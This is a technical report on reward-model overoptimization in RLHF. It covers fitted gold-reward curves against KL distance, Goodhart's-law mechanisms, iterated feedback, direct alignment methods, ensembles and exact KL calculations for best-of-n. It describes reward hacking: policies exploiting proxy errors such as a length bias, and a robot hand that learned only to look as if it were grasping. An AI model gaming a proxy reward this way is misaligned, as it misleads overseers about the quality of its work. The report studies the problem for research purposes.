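# Reward-overoptimization curves: what theory derives and what experiments fit

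## Proxy reward, gold reward and the distance a policy moves

Reward-model overoptimization can occur when developers train a language model against an automatic score of answer quality. The answers improve at first, but past some point the score keeps rising while the answers get worse. The problem arises in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides into three steps. Developers first teach a language model to answer users' questions. Then they collect people's preferences between pairs of answers and train a second model, the reward model, to predict them. Last, they adjust the language model so that its answers score higher with the reward model. Overoptimization occurs in this third step because the reward model is only an estimate of what people prefer.

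In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained language models to summarize Reddit posts, optimizing a range of policies to different strengths against an early version of their reward model. A policy is a language model treated as a set of probabilities for the answers it might give to a prompt. Paid labelers compared the policies' summaries with ones the posters had written. Light optimization improved the summaries. Under stronger optimization, the labelers' approval fell below what the reward model predicted, and eventually the reward model's scores were anti-correlated with the labelers' choices.

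### Learning a score from comparisons

People usually find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to grade one answer on a scale, so the training data consist of comparisons: a prompt, the answer a person chose, and the answer that person rejected. To get a score out of comparisons, developers use the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952. It assumes that every answer i has a hidden strength p_i, and that a judge prefers i to j with probability p_i / (p_i + p_j). If r_i is the logarithm of p_i, this becomes

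P(i preferred to j) = σ(r_i − r_j), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Two answers with equal scores each win half the time. An answer that scores 1 point higher than another wins about 73% of comparisons, and one that scores 3 points higher wins about 95%.

The reward model is normally a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number, r, for a prompt and an answer. Training makes the observed choices as probable as possible by minimizing the average of −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected). The loss for a pair is 0.69 if the two scores tie, 0.31 if the chosen answer leads by 1, and 1.31 if it trails by 1. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, calls this procedure logistic regression on reward differences.

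Only differences between scores affect the predicted preferences, so a raw score of 2.5 has no meaning by itself. Adding a constant to every score changes no prediction, and the constant can even differ between prompts, because both answers in a comparison share a prompt. Researchers therefore fix the zero by convention. Stiennon and colleagues, for example, shifted their scores so that the human-written reference summaries averaged 0.

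To check a reward model, developers keep some comparisons out of training and count how often the model gives the higher score to the answer the person chose. Guessing would get 50% right, and 100% is unrealistic because people disagree with each other. When Stiennon and colleagues tested their larger reward model on news summaries, a kind of text it had not seen in training, it matched the labelers' choices 66.5% of the time, about as often as two labelers matched each other (66.9%).

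Held-out accuracy, however, counts correct orderings but ignores how large the mistakes are, and it is usually measured on the same sort of answers as the training data. The same reward model was biased toward longer summaries. The researchers had labelers make small edits that improved a summary. When the edit also made the summary shorter, human evaluators preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, while the reward model preferred it only 62.6% of the time. Such a bias lowers accuracy only slightly on ordinary pairs, but it matters much more once someone searches for the highest-scoring answer. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) traces the difficulty to developers fitting the reward to comparisons and then training a policy on it, since a reward that fits the comparisons well may still produce a poor policy.

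### Two ways of pushing the score up

U is the score the learned reward model gives an answer, and π0 is the base policy, the language model before any optimization.

Best-of-n sampling is the simpler method. The base policy generates n answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them all, and the user sees the one with the highest U. Increasing n strengthens the optimization without changing the language model's weights.

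Reinforcement learning does change the weights. The model writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm (in most of this literature PPO, short for proximal policy optimization) makes high-scoring answers more probable, over and over. Developers often add a penalty for drifting from the base policy. Instead of U(y), the algorithm then maximizes

U(y) − τ · log( π(y) / π0(y) ),

where π is the current policy and τ sets the strength of the penalty. An answer that has become far more probable than it was at the start loses part of its reward. Stiennon and colleagues had two reasons for including the term. It discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer, and it keeps the policy near the sort of text that the reward model saw in training.

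*Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) states that, with the penalty in place, the ideal policy π(y) is proportional to π0(y) · exp(U(y)/τ). This policy multiplies each answer's probability under the base policy π0 by a factor that grows exponentially with the answer's score U(y), then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. This operation is called exponential tilting, and its strength is λ = 1/τ. Real training runs only approximate the ideal policy.

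Developers can also drop the penalty and stop training early instead. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, set the penalty to zero in most of their runs. When they varied it, gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved, and the penalty acted much like early stopping. They add that this result may be sensitive to the training settings. PPO itself also limits how much the policy can change from one update to the next.

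### Distance from the base policy

Both methods move the language model away from where it started, and to compare runs researchers need a number for how far. They use the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence, written K, which is the penalty's log-ratio averaged over the answers of the optimized policy:

K = Σ π(y) · log( π(y) / π0(y) ),

with the sum running over all answers y. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. K is zero when the two policies are identical and positive otherwise.

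Take a prompt with two possible answers, A and B, which the base policy gives with probability 0.5 each. Suppose optimization raises the probability of A to 0.6. Then K = 0.6 · log(0.6/0.5) + 0.4 · log(0.4/0.5) = 0.109 − 0.089 = 0.020 nats. Larger shifts give these values, with d standing for the square root of K:

| Probability of A | K (nats) | d = √K |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.020 | 0.142 |
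| 0.7 | 0.082 | 0.287 |
| 0.8 | 0.193 | 0.439 |
| 0.9 | 0.368 | 0.607 |

Doubling the shift from 0.1 to 0.2 multiplies K by about four and d by about two, because K has its minimum, zero, at the base policy. Near a minimum a smooth function has no linear part, so K starts out growing with the square of the change (here K ≈ 2ε² for a shift of ε). If A is worth 1 and B is worth 0, every shift of 0.1 adds 0.1 to the average reward. Plotted against K, reward therefore rises vertically at the origin, while against d it starts as a straight line with a finite slope. That is why the curves in this field have d on the horizontal axis. In the last row of the table, d is already no longer quite proportional to the shift, and language-model experiments go much further from the base policy. In the work of Gao and colleagues, best-of-n lies at about 6 nats for n = 1,000 and about 10 for n = 60,000, or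 d of roughly 2.4 and 3.2.

For a policy trained by reinforcement learning nobody can sum over all possible answers, so researchers sample answers from it and average the log-ratio.

K counts any change in the policy, useful or not. A model that began every answer with the same pointless phrase would have a large K but no gain in quality. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needed far more K than best-of-n for a comparable change in quality. They advise against using K to compare the amount of optimization across methods, though it orders runs well within one method.

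### The gold reward, the error, and Goodhart's law

U is the proxy reward, V is the gold reward, which the experimenter treats as the truth, and X = U − V is the reward error. When X is positive, the reward model overrates the answer. The subtraction makes sense only if U and V are on a common scale, so Gao and colleagues shift every reward model's scores so that the base policy averages 0, and then rescale the proxy scores.

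The papers use other letters, and some of them clash. Gao and colleagues use X for the gold reward and Z for the noise. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, use G for the goal and M for the metric, and *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) has M = G + ξ. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, define the gap as true reward minus proxy, so it has the opposite sign to X in this report. The most confusing letter is β, which Stiennon and colleagues and Wang and colleagues use for the penalty strength, called τ above, while Gao and colleagues use it for a coefficient of the later fall in gold reward.

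The general principle behind all of this is Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975, about British monetary policy, that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it". The popular version is that a measure which becomes a target stops being a good measure. Manheim and Garrabrant separate four mechanisms:

- Regressional: choosing answers for a high U also chooses for a high X, so V comes out lower than U suggests.
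- Extremal: answers with extreme U may be unlike the ordinary answers on which people saw U and V go together, and the old relation may fail there.
- Causal: someone raises U by a route that does not pass through V, so V stays where it was.
- Adversarial: another agent with goals of its own exploits the fact that people are selecting on U.

Gao and colleagues illustrate the extremal kind with answer length. If longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, the reward model will keep rewarding length after extra words stop helping. They had seen optimized policies produce very long answers where people would have wanted short ones. They expect this mechanism to cause most of the eventual fall in V, but that is their interpretation, since they ran no experiment that separates the four kinds. They thought the models of 2022 were too weak for the adversarial kind to appear.

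### A large reward model in place of people

Drawing a curve of V against d requires measuring V at many points, which is prohibitively expensive with human judges. The effects are small, so each point needs many labels, and each new reward model needs its own set of points. Gao and colleagues avoided this expense with a synthetic setup in which a large reward model replaces the human judges.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" uses the score from a 6-billion-parameter reward model, taken from OpenAI's InstructGPT project, as the gold reward V. It samples pairs of answers to the same prompts and labels the answer with the higher V as preferred. This produces 100,000 comparisons, a tenth of which are held out for testing. It trains proxy models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest, then optimizes against a proxy and measures V at every stage, at almost no cost.

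One sample prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With n = 10, best-of-n picked "A sponge", which had U = 0.23 and V = 0.48. With n = 100, it picked a sentence about a tornado, which had U = 0.90 and V = −0.34, so the reward error (U − V) was about 1.2. Scores on a single prompt vary this much, and the curve is smooth only when averaged over many prompts.

The setup is still in use. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) describes a gold model built from Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and trained on two public sets of human comparisons. The gold model, which stands in for the true reward, has 75.2% accuracy on held-out pairs, so it disagrees with the human label on about one pair in four.

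The setup leaves out the mismatch between labels and what people really want. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work, and give the example of a robot hand, trained on human feedback, that learned only to look as if it were grasping a ball. The labelers approved, and a gold model trained on their labels would also score the behavior highly. Stiennon and colleagues mention an earlier summarization project in which labelers rated the model's summaries highly but the researchers thought them fairly poor. In a synthetic experiment, V is only a larger model's score, so human satisfaction could peak before V does. The gold and proxy models may also share mistakes because their architectures are similar, and the synthetic labels have none of the noise of human ones. Real labelers in the Reddit experiment also saw a rise and a fall, which is some reassurance, but this does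 not settle whether the exact shape carries over.

The theory has to account for the exact shape of the curve. Gao and colleagues arrived at their formulas for V in terms of d by trying several on their data and keeping those that fitted and extrapolated best. Such a formula summarizes measurements and can predict well even if no one knows why it holds. A derivation instead starts from assumptions, for instance about how the reward error is distributed, and works out what shape they imply. They also prove that if V and X are independent and normally distributed, V must keep rising as U rises, but their measured V rises and then falls. At least one of the assumptions is therefore false for their reward models, and the proof alone does not identify which.

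## The curves fitted in experiments

Gao and colleagues needed two formulas, because the gold reward followed a differently shaped curve under best-of-n sampling than under reinforcement learning. With V for the gold reward averaged over prompts and d for the square root of the KL divergence, they fitted

Best-of-n sampling: V(d) = d · (α − β·d)

Reinforcement learning: V(d) = d · (α − β·log d)

where log is the natural logarithm. Both curves start from V = 0, the base policy's average on the shifted scale. The researchers also divide the gold scores by their standard deviation, so V = 0.5 means a gain of half a standard deviation. Each combination of method and reward model has its own α and β, both positive. If β were zero, the gold reward would rise in proportion to d forever.

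All the models came from the GPT-3 family. The policies had 1.2 billion parameters in most runs and 6 billion in a few, and they had trained on human-written demonstrations before optimization began. The researchers also trained two proxies smaller than 3 million parameters but left them out because they did barely better than guessing and did not fit the trend. Drawing the comparison labels at random, instead of always favoring the answer with the higher gold score, gave noisier results.

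### Where the curves peak

The best-of-n curve has slope α − 2βd, so it peaks at d = α/(2β), where its height is α²/(4β). With the illustrative values α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gold reward peaks at d = 2 (K = 4 nats, or n of about 150) with V = 1.

The reinforcement-learning curve has slope α − β − β·log d, which is zero at the peak, d = exp(α/β − 1). At that point α − β·log d equals β, so the height is β·exp(α/β − 1). With α = 1 and β = 0.4, the peak is at d = 4.5 and V = 1.8.

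In one caption in the paper, Gao and colleagues confuse the position of the peak with its height. The caption is for a plot of the maximum gold scores that the best-of-n formula predicts, and it gives the maximum as α/2β, which is the position. The height is α²/4β, which is α/2 times the position, so the two are equal only if α is 2. It is unclear from the caption which of them the plot shows. The 2023 conference version has the same caption.

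The formulas are easier to compare after dividing d and V by their values at the peak. If x is the rescaled distance, the best-of-n law becomes x(2 − x) and the reinforcement-learning law becomes x(1 − log x). Neither has any free parameters left, so α and β set only the position and height of the peak, and each formula determines the rest of its curve's shape.

| Distance, as a multiple of the peak distance | Best-of-n: share of the peak gain | Reinforcement learning: share of the peak gain |
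|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.61 |
| 3 | −3.00 | −0.30 |

The best-of-n curve is a parabola, symmetric about its peak, so a policy that goes twice as far as the peak has lost its whole gain in gold reward over the base policy. Under the reinforcement-learning formula, a policy at that distance keeps 61% of the peak gain, and the gain falls to zero only at e ≈ 2.7 times the peak distance. In both formulas V eventually falls without limit, which no experiment could observe.

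### Choosing the formulas

Gao and colleagues found the formulas by trying them on all their curves for different reward-model sizes and amounts of data. A formula chosen because it fits a set of curves will fit those curves, so that fit is weak evidence for the formula. For best-of-n, they also tested their choice on new data. They chose the parabola using results up to n = 1,000, then ran an experiment up to n = 60,000, and the parabola predicted the new results well.

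This is the best evidence for either formula, although the sixtyfold increase in n raised d by only about 30%, from 2.4 to 3.2. For best-of-n, K is roughly log n − 1, so reaching d = 4 would take some 24 million answers per prompt. An experiment that stops at d = 3.2 would show no fall for a proxy whose peak lies beyond that point.

For reinforcement learning the check was weaker. The researchers fitted the formula to the low-KL part of each curve and compared its continuation with the rest, but they had seen the full curves when they chose the formula. They also tried several alternatives:

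| Formula for V(d) | Free parameters | Slope at d = 0 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| d · (α − β·log d) | 2 | infinite | kept |
| d · (α − β·log(1 + d)) | 2 | α | substantially worse extrapolation |
| d · (α − β·log(ε + d)) | 3 | finite | needs an extra parameter, ε |
| d · (α − β·d^γ) | 3 | α | needs an extra parameter, γ; best fits had small γ |

The three-parameter formula in the last row connects the two laws. With γ = 1 it is the best-of-n parabola. When γ is small, d^γ is close to 1 + γ·log d, so the formula is close to d · ((α − β) − βγ·log d), which is the reinforcement-learning law with α − β and βγ as its coefficients. In fits to the reinforcement-learning data, γ tended toward zero, and the researchers took that limit to drop the third parameter.

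The logarithmic formula has an infinite slope at the origin, because −β·log d grows without bound as d shrinks. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this and say that the formula probably fails near the origin. The numerical effect is mild because a logarithm grows slowly. With α = 1 and β = 0.4, the slope is 0.6 at d = 1 and only 2.4 at d = 0.01. The infinite slope matters more for theory. A derivation that starts from small changes to a policy will normally give a reward that is at first a straight line in d with a finite slope, as in the two-answer example of the previous section, so it cannot reproduce this formula close to the origin.

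The proxy reward U was hard to fit, although it looks almost like a straight line in d. The best-of-n proxy scores bend slightly downward, so a straight line fitted them poorly. Fitting the same two formulas to the proxy scores gave much smaller values of β for best-of-n, as expected for a curve that never turns down, but the fits systematically underestimated the proxy reward at higher KL. At large distances, U seemed to grow roughly in proportion to d under both methods. A theory that predicts how V changes with d usually predicts U as well, so the proxy curves could provide a second test of the theory, but the published formulas do not summarize those curves accurately enough for that purpose.

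Each fit has two free parameters. The researchers do not say how many points they used in each fit, and the number would be less informative than usual because the points are not independent. For best-of-n, they drew one large pool of answers per prompt and used a statistical estimator to compute the average result for every intermediate n from that pool, so neighboring points share most of their data and their errors are correlated. In reinforcement learning, the points come from successive stages of a training run. The curves therefore look smoother than they would if each point came from a separate experiment, which makes it harder to tell which of two good formulas fits slightly better.

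### What the coefficients measure

Gao and colleagues interpret α using an identity for normally distributed rewards and noise, under which selecting for a high U raises real quality and noise in fixed proportion. On that view, the gap between the slope of the proxy reward and α measures how much of the optimization goes into noise, which is the regressional kind of Goodhart's law. In the original paper, they attributed β mostly to the extremal kind. The main text of the conference version keeps the interpretation of α but omits that of β.

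In the best-of-n law, α has a well-defined meaning as the slope of the gold curve at the origin. In the reinforcement-learning law, setting d = 1 gives V = α, so α is just the gold reward at K = 1 nat. Measuring K in bits instead of nats multiplies d by about 1.2, and rewriting the formula in the new unit gives a new α that mixes the old α with some of the old β. The same change only rescales each coefficient in the best-of-n law. Because the reinforcement-learning α mixes with β when the unit changes, it cannot cleanly isolate one mechanism, and I would not expect a derivation to recover it as a meaningful constant.

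### Reward-model size, policy size and the KL penalty

Gao and colleagues varied the size of the proxy reward model while keeping the policy at 1.2 billion parameters and the data at 90,000 comparisons. For best-of-n, α and β both changed smoothly, roughly linearly with the logarithm of the reward model's parameter count. For reinforcement learning, they could use the same α for all sizes and vary only β. In both cases, larger reward models had a lower β and reached higher gold scores.

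A shared α cuts the number of free parameters almost in half, which counts in the formula's favor. It also forces every reinforcement-learning curve through the same point at d = 1, where V = α, and the curves diverge beyond it. Below d = 1 the logarithm is negative, so the formula assigns higher gold rewards to proxies with a larger β, which are the smaller and worse ones. This is probably another sign of the formula's problems near the origin.

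These trends make it possible to predict the peak for a reward model that nobody has optimized against yet, but the reinforcement-learning prediction is very sensitive to errors in β because α/β sits inside an exponential. If β drops by 20%, the best-of-n peak moves 25% further out and rises by 25%. In the reinforcement-learning example above, the same drop (from 0.4 to 0.32) moves the peak from d = 4.5 to 8.4 and raises it by about half. The logarithmic trend also cannot continue indefinitely, because a β that falls by a fixed amount with each tenfold increase in size eventually reaches zero, and the formula then has no peak.

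The synthetic setup may also make large proxies look more robust than they are. The conference version adds a warning that the method gives only a lower bound on overoptimization, and that the underestimate probably worsens as the proxy approaches the size of the gold model. The largest proxy had half as many parameters as the gold model. Some of the decline in β could therefore occur because larger proxies are more similar to the gold model, and that part would not carry over to a proxy for human judgment. The experiments do not separate this effect from a real gain in robustness.

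The amount of training data mattered too, but the coefficients followed no comparably clean trend.

Policy size had less effect than the researchers expected. When optimized against a 12-million-parameter proxy, the 6-billion-parameter policy started out better than the 1.2-billion one and gained less. But gold reward peaked at almost the same KL for both, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was nearly identical, even though a more capable policy might be expected to find the reward model's mistakes sooner. A 3-billion-parameter proxy gave similar results. The experiments covered only two policy sizes, both small by current standards, so they are weak evidence about much larger models.

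The KL penalty acted like early stopping on the gold reward. At a given KL, runs with a penalty reached a higher proxy reward U but no measurably higher gold reward V. Because the penalty widened this gap, the researchers left it out of their other runs. PPO's built-in limit on each update also slows the growth of K, but it seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty. The researchers say they do not know why.

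KL also grows differently in reinforcement learning than in best-of-n. Best-of-n only picks among the base policy's answers, and K grows with the logarithm of n. In reinforcement learning each step starts from the previous step's policy, and without a penalty K grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. Much of the difference between the two laws may come from this. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold reward against the proxy reward instead of d, the two methods looked far more alike, though reinforcement learning began with a larger gap between U and V and later peaked at a higher V. So a theory of the reward error alone might explain how V depends on U for both methods, but explaining how V depends on d also requires an account of how K grows under each algorithm.

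### Several rounds of feedback

Developers often repeat the whole procedure: they collect new comparisons on the optimized policy's answers, train a new reward model, and optimize again. Gao and colleagues used their reinforcement-learning law to estimate the benefit. They assumed that α and β stay the same in every round, and that distances add up, so that k rounds of length d/k cover a total distance d. The second assumption rests on their observation that K grows with the square of the number of steps, which makes d grow in proportion to the steps. Adding up the rounds gives

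V = k · (d/k) · (α − β·log(d/k)) = d · (α − β·log d + β·log k).

Over the same distance, k rounds gain β·d·log k more than a single round. The peak is k times as far out and k times as high. This follows almost directly from the assumptions, because if every round repeats the first exactly, k rounds that each stop at their own peak must produce k times as much reward as one.

The formula also implies that reward grows without limit as a fixed total distance is split into more rounds. This happens because the curve has infinite slope at the origin, so very short rounds gain an implausible amount of reward per unit of distance. Under the same two assumptions, the best-of-n law gives d · (α − β·d/k), which never exceeds α·d, however many rounds there are. Gao and colleagues note that their result must fail beyond some number of rounds and below some minimum distance, but they do not determine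 either limit.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF with small open models. The policy was a 410-million-parameter Pythia model, the proxies had as few as 70 million parameters, and a 7-billion-parameter reward model served as the gold model. Each round collected preferences on 1,000 instructions, and they repeated most configurations with eight random seeds. Overoptimization shrank from round to round as the reward models came closer to the gold model. However, gains in gold reward tailed off after three rounds for most configurations, and a small amount of overoptimization remained after the fourth round regardless of the design.

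Both findings are hard to reconcile with constant coefficients. The shrinking overoptimization suggests that β falls over the rounds, which would help, but the flattening gains suggest that something else gets worse, perhaps because the policy approaches the best answers it can produce. The experimental setup differs from the one in the formula, so the comparison is loose. The best results came from training each reward model on the pooled comparisons of all rounds, and in some configurations the policy restarted from its original state every time, so the distances did not add up. Wolf and colleagues found restarting robust, whereas policies that continued from earlier rounds often failed to recover from early overoptimization. The formula has no term for this lasting damage.

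### Direct alignment methods

Some training methods have no separate reward model, and their results follow similar curves. Direct preference optimization (DPO) is based on the exponentially tilted policy, which is the ideal result of training with a penalty of strength τ. Solving this policy's formula for the reward gives U(y) = τ · log(π(y)/π0(y)), up to a constant for each prompt. Developers substitute this expression into the logistic loss for comparisons and train the language model directly, so that the log-ratio is higher for the chosen answer than for the rejected one. The policy therefore contains an implicit reward model. IPO (identity preference optimization) and SLiC (sequence likelihood calibration) replace the logistic loss with a quadratic loss and a hinge loss respectively.

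Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters with all three methods on 92,000 comparisons of Reddit summaries. They used seven values of the penalty strength τ to produce policies at different distances from the base policy. They replaced the gold reward with a win rate, which is how often GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to one from the dataset on 256 held-out prompts.

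All three methods produced hump-shaped curves. Under loose penalties, the 6.9-billion-parameter models did best after a quarter of a pass through the data, then got worse while K kept growing. The smallest model overoptimized almost at once, and IPO was the method least prone to overoptimization. DPO and SLiC produced similar humps with Gemma2-2b on a different dataset.

They then fitted the reinforcement-learning law, with the win rate in place of V, and reported that it halved the root-mean-square error compared with a quadratic in K. They also reported that a quadratic in d fits about as well, so the result gives no reason to prefer the logarithmic law over the parabola that Gao and colleagues used for best-of-n. The quadratic in K fits worse because the win rate rises steeply from the start. Since K = d², that quadratic contains only d² and d⁴ besides a constant, so it starts out flat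 when plotted against d. Any formula with a term proportional to d can capture the steep rise.

The data could hardly have settled that question. Seven penalty strengths give seven end-of-training points for each method and model size to fit two free parameters. The researchers also made plots that include four intermediate checkpoints per run, but these checkpoints are not independent runs. With 256 prompts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 3 percentage points if every prompt counts as one independent comparison. The gap between the two formulas near the peak is about as large.

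A win rate is also a poor substitute for reward when studying the reward's tails. It stays between 0 and 100%, while both laws fall without limit, so it cannot show whether quality keeps dropping or levels off at a low value. It also compresses large differences at the top. In the Bradley–Terry model, doubling a lead from 3 points to 6 raises the win rate only from 95% to 99.8%. The base policy already wins some comparisons, but the formula requires V = 0 at d = 0, so a fit to raw win rates needs some correction at the origin. These methods also produce no proxy score on the same scale as the win rate, so one cannot compute the reward error X from the results or examine its distribution.

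Rafailov and colleagues also propose a different explanation for the hump. The usual explanation is that the policy generates new answers during training and can find ones that a separate reward model overrates. In DPO, the policy trains only on fixed comparisons, but these cover a tiny fraction of the possible answers, and the loss places little constraint on the rest. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, and the data contain one comparison in which A beats B and one in which B beats A. The loss requires only that A and B keep the same log-ratio. A policy that splits its probability evenly between A and B meets this requirement, but so does one that puts nearly all its probability on the third answer, which no one has judged. In a small artificial decision problem, the researchers observed all three methods shift substantial probability onto sequences absent from the data.

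If this is right, the same formula fits curves produced by two different processes, so a good fit is weak evidence for any particular mechanism.

### Ensembles and other later experiments

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) rebuilt the synthetic setup from open models in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. Their policy had 1.4 billion parameters, and their proxy reward models had 7 million, 44 million and 1.3 billion. The gold reward model had 7 billion parameters and was trained on human preferences. In some experiments they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between human labelers. They describe their reproduction of the earlier results as qualitative and present their main results as curves and final scores, without estimates of α and β.

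Their main experiment replaced the single reward model with five, trained on the same data from different random seeds. They combined the five scores by taking the mean, the lowest score, or the mean minus a penalty for disagreement. Under best-of-n, neither the lowest score nor the penalized mean produced any overoptimization up to n = 12,500. The plain mean did overoptimize when the labels were noisy, presumably because one model's large error can still raise the average.

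In the best-of-n law, these ensembles either reduce β to zero or lower it so far that the peak lies outside the range of the experiment. It is unclear which, because the largest n tested was 12,500, which corresponds to 8.4 nats, or d = 2.9. Extending the range would take a lot of computing time, since generating and scoring 12,500 answers for each of 1,000 prompts already took about 700 hours on an A100 graphics processor.

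Under PPO, where most runs stayed below 150 nats, the same ensembles reduced overoptimization without eliminating it. Adding a small KL penalty of 0.01 removed the rest without noticeably reducing performance. A single reward model needed a penalty twenty times as large, which significantly lowered the final gold reward. This loss does not necessarily contradict the idea that the penalty merely stops training early. Stopping at the peak should not lower the gold reward, but a penalty of fixed strength may stop a run well before its peak.

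Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, fitted two-parameter curves to the peak gold reward of ten models as a function of the number of training comparisons. These fits do not revise earlier findings about the shape of V against d.

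## What can be computed exactly for best-of-n sampling

A short calculation gives the distance between the best-of-n policy and the base policy. It works for any distribution of rewards, as long as the base policy practically never repeats an answer and the proxy never gives two answers the same score.

### The distribution of the chosen answer

The quantile u of an answer is the probability that a new answer from the base policy to the same prompt has a lower proxy reward U. An answer at u = 0.9 scores higher than 90% of the base policy's answers. The quantile of a single answer from the base policy is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.

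In best-of-n sampling, the chosen answer's quantile is below u only if the quantiles of all n draws are below u, which happens with probability u^n. Differentiating gives the density of the chosen answer's quantile, n·u^(n−1).

The base policy's density over quantiles is 1 everywhere, so n·u^(n−1) is also the ratio π(y)/π0(y) for an answer at quantile u. This ratio is largest at u = 1, where it equals n. With n = 16, the highest-scoring answers become 16 times as likely, answers near u = 0.83 keep their old probability, and the median answer becomes about 2,000 times less likely.

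K is the average logarithm of this ratio over the chosen answers:

K = ∫ n·u^(n−1) · log(n·u^(n−1)) du = log n + (n−1) · ∫ n·u^(n−1) · log u du,

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. Integrating the last one by parts gives −∫ u^(n−1) du = −1/n. Therefore

K = log n − (n−1)/n.

The same density gives the chi-squared divergence, another measure of distance. It is the average of the squared ratio under the base policy, minus 1, which equals ∫ n²·u^(2n−2) du − 1 = n²/(2n−1) − 1.

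| n (also the largest density ratio) | K (nats) | d = √K | Chi-squared divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.193 | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| 16 | 1.835 | 1.35 | 7.26 |
| 1,000 | 5.909 | 2.43 | 499 |
| 60,000 | 10.002 | 3.16 | 29,999 |

Between the last two rows, the chi-squared divergence grows sixtyfold, while d grows by only 30%. K averages the logarithm of the ratio, so it increases little when a few answers become tens of thousands of times more likely. A reward model's mistakes on those answers are weighted by the ratio itself, which is why some error bounds for reward models use the chi-squared divergence instead.

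### Prompts with few plausible answers

On some prompts, language models give the same response more than once. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that log n − (n−1)/n is then only an upper bound on K. They list Stiennon and colleagues, Gao and colleagues, and Coste and colleagues among those who had used this formula as the exact value.

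An answer with base probability p occupies an interval of quantiles of width p, from a to b. Best-of-n returns this answer with probability b^n − a^n. The KL formula treats each point in the interval as a separate answer with its own probability ratio, but the whole interval is one answer with one ratio. Merging the points averages their ratios, which can only lower the KL divergence.

*Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) proves the same bound in a different way that also allows ties in the reward. It shows that the formula is exact when no two answers have the same score and the scores have a continuous, strictly increasing distribution function.

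Beirami and colleagues illustrate the gap with a prompt that has two equally likely answers, one of which scores higher. Best-of-n returns the worse answer only if all n draws produce it, which has probability 2^(−n). As n grows, the policy returns the better answer almost every time, so its true K approaches log 2, or 0.693 nats, while the formula keeps rising.

| n | K from the formula | True K | Beirami and colleagues' estimator |
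|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.193 | 0.131 | 0.179 |
| 4 | 0.636 | 0.459 | 0.499 |
| 16 | 1.835 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 1,000 | 5.909 | 0.693 | 0.693 |

In general, the true K approaches −log p as n grows, where p is the base policy's probability of the highest-scoring answer, but it can level off along the way. In another of their examples, the highest-scoring of five possible answers has probability 1 in 10,000, and the other four are equally likely. K first settles near log 4, about 1.4 nats, because best-of-n almost always returns the best of the four common answers. It rises again only when n is large enough for the samples to be likely to include the rare answer, and ends near 9.2 nats.

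Beirami and colleagues also proved that the gap is at most 2n(n−1)·C, where C is the probability that two independent answers from the base policy are identical. For n = 1,000, this guarantees an error below 0.1 nats only if C is under about 5 in 100 million. Long free-form answers can easily meet that condition, but short factual ones cannot. When they ran Google's Gemma 9B on "What is the capital of France?", the formula was already loose at n of about 20. They picked their example prompts by hand, so the examples don't show how common the problem is.

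Their better estimator uses one extra number, the base policy's probability ε of the answer that best-of-n chose. Let q = (1−ε)^n, the probability that n draws all miss that answer. The estimate is

q · (log n + (n−1)·log(1−ε) − (n−1)/n) + (1−q) · log((1−q)/ε),

averaged over chosen answers. The second term treats the chosen answer as the highest-scoring one and uses its real probability. The first term treats all lower-scoring answers as if they were infinitely finely divided, as the old formula does for every answer. When ε is tiny, the whole expression reduces to log n − (n−1)/n.

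Beirami and colleagues proved that the estimate never exceeds the old formula. They conjecture, but have not proved, that its average is never below the true K. The conjecture held in tens of thousands of random numerical tests. The estimate can vary a lot between draws when a rare, high-scoring answer appears in only some of them.

The gap affects the fitted curves because researchers used the formula to place their best-of-n points on the horizontal axis. Each point belongs at a smaller d than plotted, so the true curve reaches a given reward at a shorter distance. Beirami and colleagues therefore call the published best-of-n curves conservative. The true curve also falls more steeply after its peak.

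How much this changes α and β depends on the mix of prompts. Suppose 10% of the prompts behave like the two-answer example and the rest follow the formula exactly. The true d is then 2.32 at n = 1,000, where the formula gives 2.43, and 3.01 at n = 60,000, where the formula gives 3.16. Both are about 5% smaller, so a parabola stays nearly parabolic, with α about 5% higher and β about 10% higher. If half the prompts were like the two-answer example, d would shrink by 8% at n = 2 and by 27% at n = 60,000, and this uneven shrinkage would change the curve's shape. Gao and colleagues' sponge riddle is a prompt with few sensible short answers, but I know of no measurement of how many of their prompts were like it.

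### One function determines the gold curve

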